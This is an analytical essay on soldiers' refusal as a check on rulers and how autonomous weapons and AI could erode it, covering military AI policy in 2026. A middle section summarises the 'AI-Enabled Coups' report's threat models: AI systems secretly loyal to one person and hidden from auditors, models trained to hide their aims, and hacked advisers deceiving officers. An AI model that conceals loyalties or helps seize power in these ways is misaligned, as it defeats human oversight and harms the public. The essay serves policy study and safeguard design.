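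The leadership faced other obstacles besides Xu. When the first columns reached the outskirts around 20 May, crowds surrounded the trucks and talked to the soldiers, and the troops pulled back. The leadership then brought in units from several military regions and spent days telling them that they faced a counter-revolutionary riot. One division commander, Xu Feng, reportedly stayed out of the centre by claiming that his radio was not picking up orders. But officers who had doubts had little way of knowing how many others shared them. Some members of the legislature's standing committee petitioned for an emergency session, which could have given officers a rival authority to obey, but the session never took place.

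The leadership in Beijing had sixteen days between Xu's refusal and the killing, enough to find another general and fresh troops, while Yoon had two and a half hours before the vote. Refusing an order mainly causes delay, and the Chinese government used the delay better than its opponents did.

Whether soldiers will fire on a crowd also depends on who is in it. Egypt's army declined to shoot the vast crowds that brought down Hosni Mubarak in February 2011. In August 2013 Egyptian security forces cleared a sit-in at Cairo's Rabaa square by supporters of Mohamed Morsi, the Islamist president whom the army had just deposed. Human Rights Watch counted at least 817 dead. Rulers can also choose soldiers who will have little sympathy for the crowd. La Boétie wrote that bad kings hire foreigners because they dare not arm the people they have wronged. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy had recruited many of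 its police and soldiers abroad and kept most of the Shia majority out of its forces. Few of those forces defected when it crushed the protests of 2011.

Even men who could refuse safely have often obeyed. In July 1942 the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men, offered to excuse those who did not feel up to shooting the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) records that only about a dozen accepted at once. More dropped out once the killing began, but most of the men assigned to shoot continued. Browning stresses their reluctance to look weak or to leave a horrible job to their comrades, so close ties within a unit can keep it shooting as well as help it refuse together.

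### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. If he keeps his forces weak, rebels or foreign enemies may defeat him, and if he builds them up, their officers can bargain with him or replace him. In 193 AD, Rome's praetorian guard murdered the emperor Pertinax and then auctioned the throne.

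Rulers usually protect themselves from their own armed forces by dividing them. A ruler sets up a palace guard, a party militia and rival intelligence services, and promotes officers for loyalty rather than skill, so that no commander can count on the others. In Singh's terms, this makes it harder for officers to coordinate. It also makes the army fight badly, because its units rarely train together and its best officers look dangerous to the ruler. The same isolation helps him against a crowd, since a colonel who doesn't want to fire cannot easily learn whether other commanders will also hold their fire.

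Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the risk of an army overthrowing its ruler is smaller than it looks. Officers who overthrow a government inherit its enemies, so a grave threat gives them a reason to stay loyal. In their model, the risk arises when the ruler and his generals disagree about how serious the threat is. The argument is a good one for states facing invasion, but it applies less well to a president whose only enemy is an unarmed crowd, because generals who depose him instead of attacking the crowd have little to fear from it.

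All these methods change which armed people a ruler relies on, but none ends the reliance. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, warns that machines might end it.

### How strong a check has refusal been?

Counting refusals probably understates their effect, because rulers who expect disobedience may never give the order. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the East German authorities had thousands of police and militia ready for a march, with soldiers in reserve. About 70,000 people turned up, some militiamen had already failed to report for duty, and no order to shoot came. Nobody can say how much this was due to doubts about obedience rather than the size of the crowd or the lack of instructions from Berlin. Obedience also has effects that go unrecorded, because when people are sure that the troops will fire, most of them stay at home and no massacre takes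 place.

Soldiers' refusal to obey has rarely protected a minority they despised. Refusal has worked best when the order was sudden and plainly unlawful, when soldiers could see that others were also holding back, and when the ruler had no time to find replacements. A court or parliament that soldiers recognise makes refusal safer, because they can present disobedience to one man as obedience to the law. Under those conditions a few hours of delay can save a constitution, but otherwise a general who refuses may simply be replaced by someone who will give the order.

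Officers can withhold their troops from a lawful government as well as from a tyrant, though nobody elected them to hold that power. Many of the 471 coup attempts in Singh's data targeted elected governments.

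## What would change if machines carried out the orders?

If machines carried out a ruler's orders to kill, soldiers could no longer stop him by refusing. Technicians, programmers and suppliers could still obstruct him as long as the machines could not run without them. The protection this offered would depend on how many of these people there were and how quickly they could act.

### Arendt on power and violence

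In her essay *Reflections on Violence* (1969), Hannah Arendt argued that power and violence are opposites, though most political theorists had treated violence as the most extreme form of power. Power, in her sense, comes from people acting together, so it needs numbers. Violence relies on implements and can, up to a point, do without numbers, since one machine-gunner can hold off hundreds of well-organised people. In *On Violence* (1970), the book that grew out of the essay, she described power at its extreme as all against one, and violence at its extreme as one against all. She added that even a tyrant needs some helpers to carry out his violence, though he may not need many.

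Arendt used the distinction to explain why badly armed people sometimes overthrow well-armed governments. Governments have always outgunned their subjects so heavily that, in her view, better weapons make hardly any difference. The outcome depends on whether soldiers and police will use their weapons, and in the Hungarian revolution of 1956 those weapons passed to the rebels within hours. She read the French crisis of May 1968 the same way. President Charles de Gaulle left Paris to see General Jacques Massu because he needed the army's support, and she believed he made concessions to get it, including an amnesty for General Raoul Salan, who had helped lead a revolt against him in 1961. She admitted that little was known about the negotiations.

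Arendt allowed one exception, for robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor completely and might let one man with a pushbutton "destroy whomever he pleases". With such an army, de Gaulle would have had no need to pardon Salan. She took the idea from the engineer M. W. Thring, who predicted in 1968 that robots would make human soldiers obsolete within a very few years. His forecast was badly wrong, which is a reason to be careful with later ones, but her argument concerns only what would follow if such machines existed.

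Her exception matches the obedience version of the claim about military AI, in which machines do exactly what the ruler orders. The delegation version is closer to bureaucracy, which she called "rule by Nobody". She thought bureaucracy was the most tyrannical form of government because it leaves no one who can be asked to answer for what it does.

Arendt also thought that violence could destroy power but never create it. A gun can produce instant obedience, but a government that rules by terror breaks down the cooperation a country depends on. She believed that Stalin's successors eased his terror because they feared it would paralyse the country. On this view, the president could clear the square with his machines and still find that the ports, power stations and tax offices worked badly. That would not help the people in the square, and Arendt expected that Gandhi's nonviolent campaign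 would have ended in massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler.

In *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (Amor Mundi, 2013), the political theorist Roger Berkowitz judged that Syria's Bashar al-Assad had survived an uprising through unlimited violence but had permanently damaged his own power. In late 2024 Assad's army fell apart in less than two weeks, when many of his soldiers would no longer fight for him, whereas a force of machines might have gone on fighting.

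### Suarez on mass armies and democracy

The American novelist Daniel Suarez made a historical argument for the same fear in a 2013 TED talk, *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*. He argued that the way people fight shapes the way they are governed. In 1400 the best weapons were so expensive that the few who could afford them dominated everyone else. Gunpowder then made armour and castles obsolete, and the size of an army began to matter more than the quality of its knights. Rulers who relied on more of their people started to share power with them. Autonomous weapons need very few people, so Suarez feared that they could reverse a five-century trend towards democracy.

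Changes in warfare have not always given ordinary people more power. Cannon at first strengthened kings, who could afford them, against nobles in castles. Needing many soldiers gave ordinary people something to bargain with, but rulers did not always have to bargain. Prussia and Russia, for example, raised huge conscript armies without giving the conscripts much say in government. Automation would take away the influence people have as soldiers but leave other sources of influence in place, such as the ruler's need for taxes and labour.

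Suarez argues more convincingly about why governments might remove people from the decision to fire. He showed two automatic sniper stations on the border between North and South Korea that could identify and shoot a person unaided. A human still decided whether to fire, but only because the operators had chosen to work that way. He described three pressures to remove the human. The video that American drones recorded for analysis grew from 71 hours in 2004 to 300,000 hours in 2011, more than people could watch. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot, which gives governments a reason to use drones that need no link. And a government may want a weapon whose wreckage would not reveal who sent it. Suarez thought the last pressure was the most powerful, but it fits his main argument least well, because criminals and private armies could use untraceable drones too.

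He also described how a government could avoid the confrontation in the square altogether. Software can use phone records, messages and payments to map who knows whom and identify the people who hold a movement together. Marketers use such maps to choose who gets free samples. A repressive government could use them to find and kill a movement's key members, and if it did so early enough, the fifty thousand would never gather and no battalion would receive an order to shoot them. Refusal by soldiers has always been a weaker check on this sort of killing, because a dozen assassinations require only a few willing men. Automation would let a government find the dozen targets quickly and repeat the process in every town.

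Suarez called for a treaty banning these weapons and for a signed identity code in every robot, so that citizens could track the machines around them. He overstated the existing protection when he said that a Pentagon directive of November 2012 required a human in every lethal decision. Neither that directive nor its 2023 successor required this.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the fullest modern version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. In April 2025 they judged that existing systems fell far short of this, but thought such AI was plausible within five to ten years.

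Part of their concern is the number of workers such AI could supply. They estimate that the largest AI company's computers could perform about 10²³ operations a second in 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI gets as much out of each operation as a brain does, that computing power would be equivalent to between a million and ten billion people. The range is so wide that the calculation is only a rough guide.

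Singular loyalty, meaning that an AI system obeys one person or office rather than the law or an institution, could arise without anyone plotting it. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, an army facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robots. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without specifying which takes priority. Later he gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out. Davidson and colleagues do not expect developers to build slavishly obedient machines by default, because soldiers, lawyers and journalists would object, but they worry that a war or another emergency would silence those objections. A ruler could also feed the robots false information to make an illegal order appear lawful.

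A secret loyalty is harder to notice. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of his engineers with AI systems, and he instructs them to build the next generation to serve him while appearing to serve its customers. That generation builds the one after it, and eventually its descendants control the army's robots. The president would then command a force that was secretly loyal to the chief executive. Researchers have already trained AI models to hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues describe the deception as basic and easy to discover. They fear that the best-equipped company will learn to hide a loyalty before outside auditors can detect it.

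If a few people had exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's, they could hack the army's existing robots, or have automated factories build weapons in secret, with no workers who might talk. They would not need to control the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept the other forces from intervening.

One of the scenarios requires no armed machines. Most officers in it rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Singh's officers had to guess what their colleagues would do, but here the plotters would use the adviser to tell them what to expect.

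| Route | What AI must be able to do | Main safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Replace soldiers and officials, in institutions that have already adopted it | Train systems to obey the law; divide command so that nobody controls enough machines for a coup; possibly forbid machines to fire on citizens at home |
| Secret loyalty | Carry out most AI research and hide an aim from testers | Independent audits with access to training data and code; several suppliers; off-switches that do not depend on the AI |
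| Exclusive access | Outclass human experts in hacking, weapons design or strategy | Give auditors, legislators and company staff access or oversight; use the best hacking tools for defence first; avoid a single national AI project |

Davidson and colleagues offer an answer to Arendt's point that violence cannot make a country work. If AI can do most jobs, a new ruler could break a strike by replacing the strikers, and later replace even the allies who had helped him. He would then have little need for power in her sense. This is the most speculative part of their case, because it requires machines that can run a port or repair a power station, which are much harder to build than machines that can shoot people in a square.

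They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards before seizing power. But they think many potential plotters would act only if an easy chance came up, so even removable safeguards might prevent attempts. This seems reasonable, because plotters tend to wait for good odds, and each control a president has to dismantle first gives his opponents another warning.

### A simple model of refusal

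A small model makes it easier to see how much automation a ruler would need. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented. Let *h* be the share of the force that humans run, *r* the share of those humans who refuse an order, and *q* the share of the whole force that the order requires. Machines never refuse. The share still available to the ruler is 1 − *hr*, so the order succeeds if

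1 − *hr* ≥ *q*

Suppose that 70% of the human soldiers refuse an order that needs 60% of the force. An all-human army has only 30% of its force left, so the order fails. As machines replace soldiers, the same rate of refusal removes less of the force. If humans make up a share *h* of the force, the share still available is 1 − 0.7*h*, which equals 0.6 when *h* is about 0.57. The ruler therefore needs to replace only a little over two-fifths of his army with machines before this rate of refusal can no longer stop the order.

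How much difference machines make depends heavily on the task. Clearing one square might take 10% of the army. If 70% of an all-human army refuses, the other 30% is more than enough, and machines make no difference. The Chinese leadership was in roughly that position in June 1989, once it had found units that would fire. But if 95% refuse, the remaining 5% is too few, and the ruler could reach 10% if machines made up just over 5% of the army. Automation therefore matters most to a ruler whom almost everyone has abandoned, and for a small task he may need few machines, provided that the soldiers who refuse don't fight them.

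The model treats the rate of refusal as fixed, which probably overstates how effective soldiers would be. If machines can do the job without any soldiers, the president may stay in office despite widespread refusal. A colonel who mainly fears prison then has a stronger reason to obey, so automating part of an army could reduce refusal in the rest of it.

The model also assumes that machines look after themselves. Let *m* be the share of maintenance workers who stop work, and suppose that this disables the same share of the machines. The force still available is then

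*h*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*)

In a half-automated army where 70% of the soldiers refuse, the ruler still has 65% of his force if the maintainers keep working, and the order succeeds. If 40% of the maintainers stop, he has 15% from the soldiers and 30% from the machines. That total of 45% is too little, so the order fails again.

| Share of the force run by humans | Force left if all maintainers work | Force left if 40% of maintainers stop |
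|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

If the order needs 60% of the force, a strike by 40% of the maintainers defeats it in every row except the last, where the ruler has exactly enough. The order fails in the half-automated army once more than 10% of the maintainers stop work, and in the fully automated army once more than 40% do.

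### Does the veto disappear or move to fewer people?

A ruler who replaces his soldiers with machines still depends on technicians and on the people who supply fuel and run networks, but their refusal takes longer to have an effect. A rifleman who refuses an order doesn't fire, while a drone that a technician charged and armed in the morning can still fly that evening, even if he has since quit. A strike by technicians could make a months-long occupation of a city difficult, but it would do little to prevent a single massacre.

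Cutting a network works faster and could ground a fleet of remotely piloted drones at once, but it would not stop autonomous weapons. The threat of jamming is one of the reasons Suarez gave for building them. The crowd would find it hard to help. Arendt observed in a footnote that rebels could not smash modern machinery of destruction because they did not know where it was or how to smash it.

Technicians may also be less inclined than soldiers to refuse. Berkowitz accepted that somebody must build, program and maintain a tyrant's drones, but he thought programmers and electricians could justify their jobs far more easily than people who arrest and kill dissenters. He offered no evidence, but the claim is plausible for someone who changes batteries in a hangar and never learns where the drones go. On the other hand, a technician can disobey more discreetly than a soldier. In *On Violence*,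 Arendt recounts how a National Guardsman facing students in Berkeley threw down his weapon, shouted that he could not stand any more, and was promptly sent for a psychiatric examination. A technician who wanted no part in an attack could report a fault in the guidance system, and his commander would need another technician to find out whether it was real.

Involving fewer people also makes a warning less likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each person who knows about an illegal plan has a 2% chance of telling a legislator or a journalist, whatever the others do. With six hundred soldiers, somebody is almost certain to talk. With thirty technicians, the chance is about 45%, and with five it is about 10%. A ruler can also investigate thirty people individually and pay them well. But thirty people who know each other can agree to refuse more easily than six hundred can.

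A ruler must also trust whoever programs his machines, and he probably can't check the code himself. This is the guardianship dilemma again, with a software company in place of the praetorian guard. He would naturally respond as rulers traditionally have, by dividing his protectors, so that no single supplier could turn the whole force against him. Davidson and colleagues also recommend using several suppliers, but to protect the public from secret loyalties. If every supplier's machines obey the same ruler, however, the arrangement protects only him. Protecting the public also requires dividing the authority to give the machines orders.

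Relying on machines also exposes the ruler to the danger that a few insiders or intruders could take over the whole force. One message might turn six hundred machines that share a software flaw, whereas it would not turn six hundred soldiers. Davidson and colleagues expect hurried designers to reuse software across many weapons, so that a small number of flaws could compromise most of them. The averages in the model do not show this risk, since a ruler might keep all of his machines or lose all of them. Fear of losing them might persuade him to keep some human soldiers. An intruder may not protect the crowd as a reluctant soldier would, because he could be a rival general or a foreign government with no objection to shooting. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, the intruder is the president himself, who hacks his own army's machines when the legislature opposes him.

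The human veto over orders to kill would disappear completely only if machines also repaired and programmed themselves and defended their own networks. Until then, fewer people would hold it, most of them far from the victims and many unable to act in time. For killings carried out in a single night, where delay saves lives, the practical effect could be nearly the same as having no veto.

A state could deliberately give the veto to someone better placed to use it. Davidson and colleagues suggest a remote off-switch under human control, which would check a president only if someone else held it, such as a court or a legislature. They also suggest requiring several people to approve any order to a large group of machines, with more approvals for bigger decisions. That would partly restore the old chain of people, from the minister to the rifleman, who could refuse an order, but a president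 who wanted to clear the square might have to win over or arrest only five of them.

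## How much of the decision to kill has been automated, and under what rules?

By late 2026, automation was most advanced in finding targets and in steering drones through the last moments of an attack. As far as public evidence shows, political leaders still decided on wars and commanders still approved campaigns. The main American rule sets conditions for autonomous weapons but forbids none of them. In November 2026, an international conference failed to open talks on a binding treaty.

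### Wars and campaigns

No public evidence suggests that software decided to attack Iran, where the United States and Israel launched their first strikes on 28 February 2026. But planned defences could leave leaders much less time to decide. On 19 May Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee about Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. According to The Cipher Brief, he said the shield had "an autonomous element" and might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it released decoys. Nobody could properly brief a president in that time, so the president would probably have to approve such shots in advance. If the shield mistook a test for an attack, it could start a war in the way Erskine and Miller feared.

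Michael also wants to use AI for battlefield management, a term that could cover anything from moving fuel to assigning weapons to targets.

### Target selection in Iran and Gaza

Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. "Orchestrate" could mean that Claude proposed the targets, or only that it summarised intelligence about targets officers had already chosen. NOTUS does not report who approved each target or how long approval took.

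A thousand attacks in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers could have spent much longer approving each target. If each target needed half an hour of checking, about 21 officers on duty around the clock could have checked them all. Planners had probably also prepared much of the first day's list before the war.

On that first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times reported that UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, and that over 100 of the victims were children under 12. The building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. American investigators said US forces had probably carried out the strike, and NOTUS reported that outdated data may have labelled the school a military site.

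More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether AI had picked out the school, and named the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to combine intelligence and find possible targets. By September the Pentagon had not released its findings. AI's part in the strike remains unknown, since a human analyst working from an old map could have made the same mistake.

More is public about Gaza, though most of it is alleged rather than confirmed. The Israeli army said in November 2023 that it used a system called the Gospel to produce targets quickly. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine*. They described a second system, Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group and at one point marked about 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer said he spent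 about 20 seconds on each name and contributed nothing beyond approving it. The officers said they knew about one name in ten was wrong. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking other intelligence.

If the officers were right, one person working eight-hour days could have approved all 37,000 names in 26 days, and about 3,700 of those names would have been mistakes. It is unknown how many of these people the army attacked because of the list. The officers also said that commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant. People set that limit for the whole campaign, and it may have led to more deaths than the software's errors did.

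### Why an approval button does not prove control

In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". According to Military Times, she argued that the person who approves a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. She said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

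A log of approvals cannot resolve her objection, because it doesn't show whether the officer checked the targets. If an officer approves 99 of 100 recommended targets, the log looks the same whether they checked all of them and found the software reliable or checked none. A training exercise could distinguish these cases by hiding ten false targets among the hundred and counting how many the officer rejects. An officer who catches nine has a good deal of control over the result, but if they catch only one, their approval means very little. Mysyshyn asked for tests of this general kind under realistic time pressure, which would also show whether operators can interrupt the system.

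The hearing opened with a story from Kirkuk, Iraq, where in 2004 Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He caught the eye of one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A system that detected only whether people were firing weapons would have marked them as targets, and an officer with 20 seconds and a still image would have had little reason to disagree. But Ellison's judgment was unusually good. A more frightened soldier might have fired, while a machine could wait because it wouldn't fear for its own life.

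Investigators may also struggle to find out why a system recommended a target. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that a small change in the input to a statistical AI system can produce a very different output. The Pentagon has lost some of its means of investigating civilian deaths. In May 2026 its inspector general found that the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. The law does not require them to do so.

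### Drones that lose their link

Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The estimate covers all drones, and many of them need a pilot from launch to impact. Russian jammers try to cut the radio link, usually in the last part of the flight, when the drone is low and close to its target. Some drones therefore carry software that takes over at this point. The pilot locks on to a vehicle in the video feed, and the drone keeps steering towards it even if the picture disappears.

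The Pentagon's definitions would make such a drone semi-autonomous, because a person has still chosen the target. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents human control. A drone that loses its link and attacks the next tank it finds is an autonomous weapon, because the Pentagon does not count choosing a general class of targets, such as one model of tank, as choosing a target. Semafor gives no figure for how often this happens. Pilots have good reason to lock onto targets themselves, because their own side's vehicles may be nearby.

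A ruler still needs people to use either kind of drone. Somebody has to carry the drone close to the front, arm it, launch it and often fly it most of the way. Ukraine has automated part of the release of weapons, but anyone in a drone crew can still refuse before launch.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The January 2023 version of U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" first to a weapon's design. Testers must check that the weapon works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. Operators must be able to understand the controls and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

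The directive's glossary doesn't define "appropriate", so an officer could apparently exercise enough judgment by setting an area, a period and a type of target before launch, without ever seeing the people the weapon attacks. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop. That may be American practice rather than something the directive requires.

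Some weapons need a special review by senior officials, in addition to the legal review that all of them need.

| Kind of weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| An operator selects each target or specific group of targets | No |
| A supervised system defends bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and targets only equipment | No |
| A supervised system defends drones or other uncrewed vehicles, and targets only equipment | No |
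| An autonomous system uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that selects people as targets | Yes, before development and again before use |

Three officials must agree at each of two reviews, one before the weapon is developed and one before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. In cases of "urgent military need", any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review.

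All of these officials work for the president. The directive may well stop the Pentagon from buying an unreliable weapon, but it was not meant to restrain a president who wants a reliable one. If he wanted armed machines for the square, officials he had nominated would review the request, and another of his nominees could waive the review.

Outsiders also can't tell how strict the review is. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that after the directive's 2023 revision, Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to name any weapon under review. Michael Horowitz, who led that revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

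The directive also does not cover systems that are not weapons, so it appears to leave out software such as Maven when it only recommends targets to a person. Public debate about the Iran war has centred on the directive even though it mostly concerns a different technology.

The Pentagon has a separate memo from 2021 on "responsible AI", but it lacks the force of a formal instruction. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the memo's principles, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of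 its ten posts. Because the sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, the results show that gaps exist but not how common they are.

Michael told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat from adversaries and lessons from Iran. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon until 3 September to revise it and called for a review every year. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the aim is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The American chain of command ends with the president, so this would not protect anyone from him. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a hasty revision could lead to more deaths from friendly fire, and that an adversary might deliberately provoke such accidents.

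The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. It may have approved one privately, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

### The money and the new command

The Pentagon asked Congress to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems, from $225 million in the 2026 financial year to about $55 billion in 2027. The request is more than 240 times the 2026 budget, but less than 4% of the $1.5 trillion that Trump wanted for defence as a whole. In early December it was unclear how much of the $55 billion the group would get. Trump was insisting that Congress could not cut the total, while a headline in Defense Daily suggested that reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority, had reached a dead end.

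On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build autonomous systems and supply them to all the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials planned to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. According to the memo, the defense secretary could delegate powers he already had if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation.

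Sources disagree about whether the Pentagon needs Congress to pass a law to create a command of this kind. Vincent writes that it does. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one himself if he notifies Congress, although the Senate must confirm its commander and the special buying powers Hegseth wants may require a law. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee has signalled doubts about the plan.

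The army, navy and air force would keep most of the purchasing and would presumably operate most of the machines, so the command would not put every American drone under one officer. But with a single headquarters setting requirements for all of them, the drones would be more likely to share software, and therefore flaws. The command would also create new careers in robotics, which adds to the number of people whose cooperation a president would need.

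### Britain, China and Russia

British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that select and attack targets, a phrase about as flexible as the American one. In June 2026 Semafor, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose the targets. One official said that Britain's adversaries would not care about keeping a human in the loop. Other NATO countries were having similar debates. If Britain dropped the requirement, a minister could let a machine choose targets without breaking the commitment to "context-appropriate" involvement.

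The British official's argument depends on what those adversaries are doing, and there is little evidence of that. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine had captured examples to examine, but it also had an interest in drawing attention to the threat and to the drone's foreign electronics.

China displayed uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but the display did not show who or what would choose their targets. In 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. China's definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted China very little.

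### The Geneva conference and the limits of a treaty

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements their experts had adopted in September. About 100 states wanted binding rules. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

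Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text grew weaker. A majority had first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning on the last night, the draft proposed only to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which might or might not be binding. Russia reportedly still objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. Løvold favours a treaty and blames both countries in his title, though in his account Russia held out longest. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules.

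The experts now have two years, until 2028, to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called in a UN committee the month before for negotiations. The text supports both views, but Russia and the United States can each use the same veto in 2028.

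Even a strict protocol would probably not protect the people in the square. The convention deals with armed conflict, and a 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars but excluded riots and other internal disturbances. When police or soldiers fire on an unarmed crowd, human rights law and the country's own law normally apply instead of the convention. States could give a new protocol a wider scope, but their debate has been about war.

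A treaty against possessing the weapons would do more, because a government cannot turn machines on its citizens if it has none. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to make or keep anti-personnel mines. States negotiated it outside the convention, so they did not need Russia or the United States to agree. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch argued in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* that major powers eventually follow such norms even if they first object.

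In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia. A member at peace can leave with only six months' notice. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce than the ban on mines, since a software update could turn a permitted remotely piloted drone into one that selects its own targets.

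## Can a legislature control force that puts no soldiers at risk?

A legislature can control such force by refusing to fund automated weapons, or by making its laws apply whenever the state kills, even if none of its soldiers are in danger. American law does not reach every such killing, because two administrations have interpreted the War Powers Resolution to exempt much drone warfare. Congress can also withhold funds, pass new statutes and investigate. Automation weakens the power over funding least, because the government still has to buy the weapons, but it makes investigation much harder.

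### The War Powers Resolution

The US Constitution lets Congress declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief, but presidents have often fought without a declaration. After Vietnam, Congress tried to force a decision on such conflicts with the *War Powers Resolution* (1973). When American armed forces enter hostilities, or are about to, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours. Within 60 days of sending that report, or of the date it was due if that is earlier, he must end the operation unless Congress has declared war, authorised the operation or extended the deadline, or cannot meet because of an attack on the country. He can take up to 30 more days if the forces need them to withdraw safely. The operation should therefore stop if Congress does nothing.

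Presidents learned to avoid starting the clock. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2015), they sent Congress 160 reports between 1975 and March 2015, but only one cited the provision that starts the clock. That report concerned the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and the fighting was over before the president filed it.

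Congress also lost its easiest way of ending a war. The 1973 law let the two houses order a withdrawal without the president's signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) explains that a later Supreme Court decision cast doubt on such orders, so Congress created a procedure for measures that the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so 34 senators can sustain it and let the war continue.

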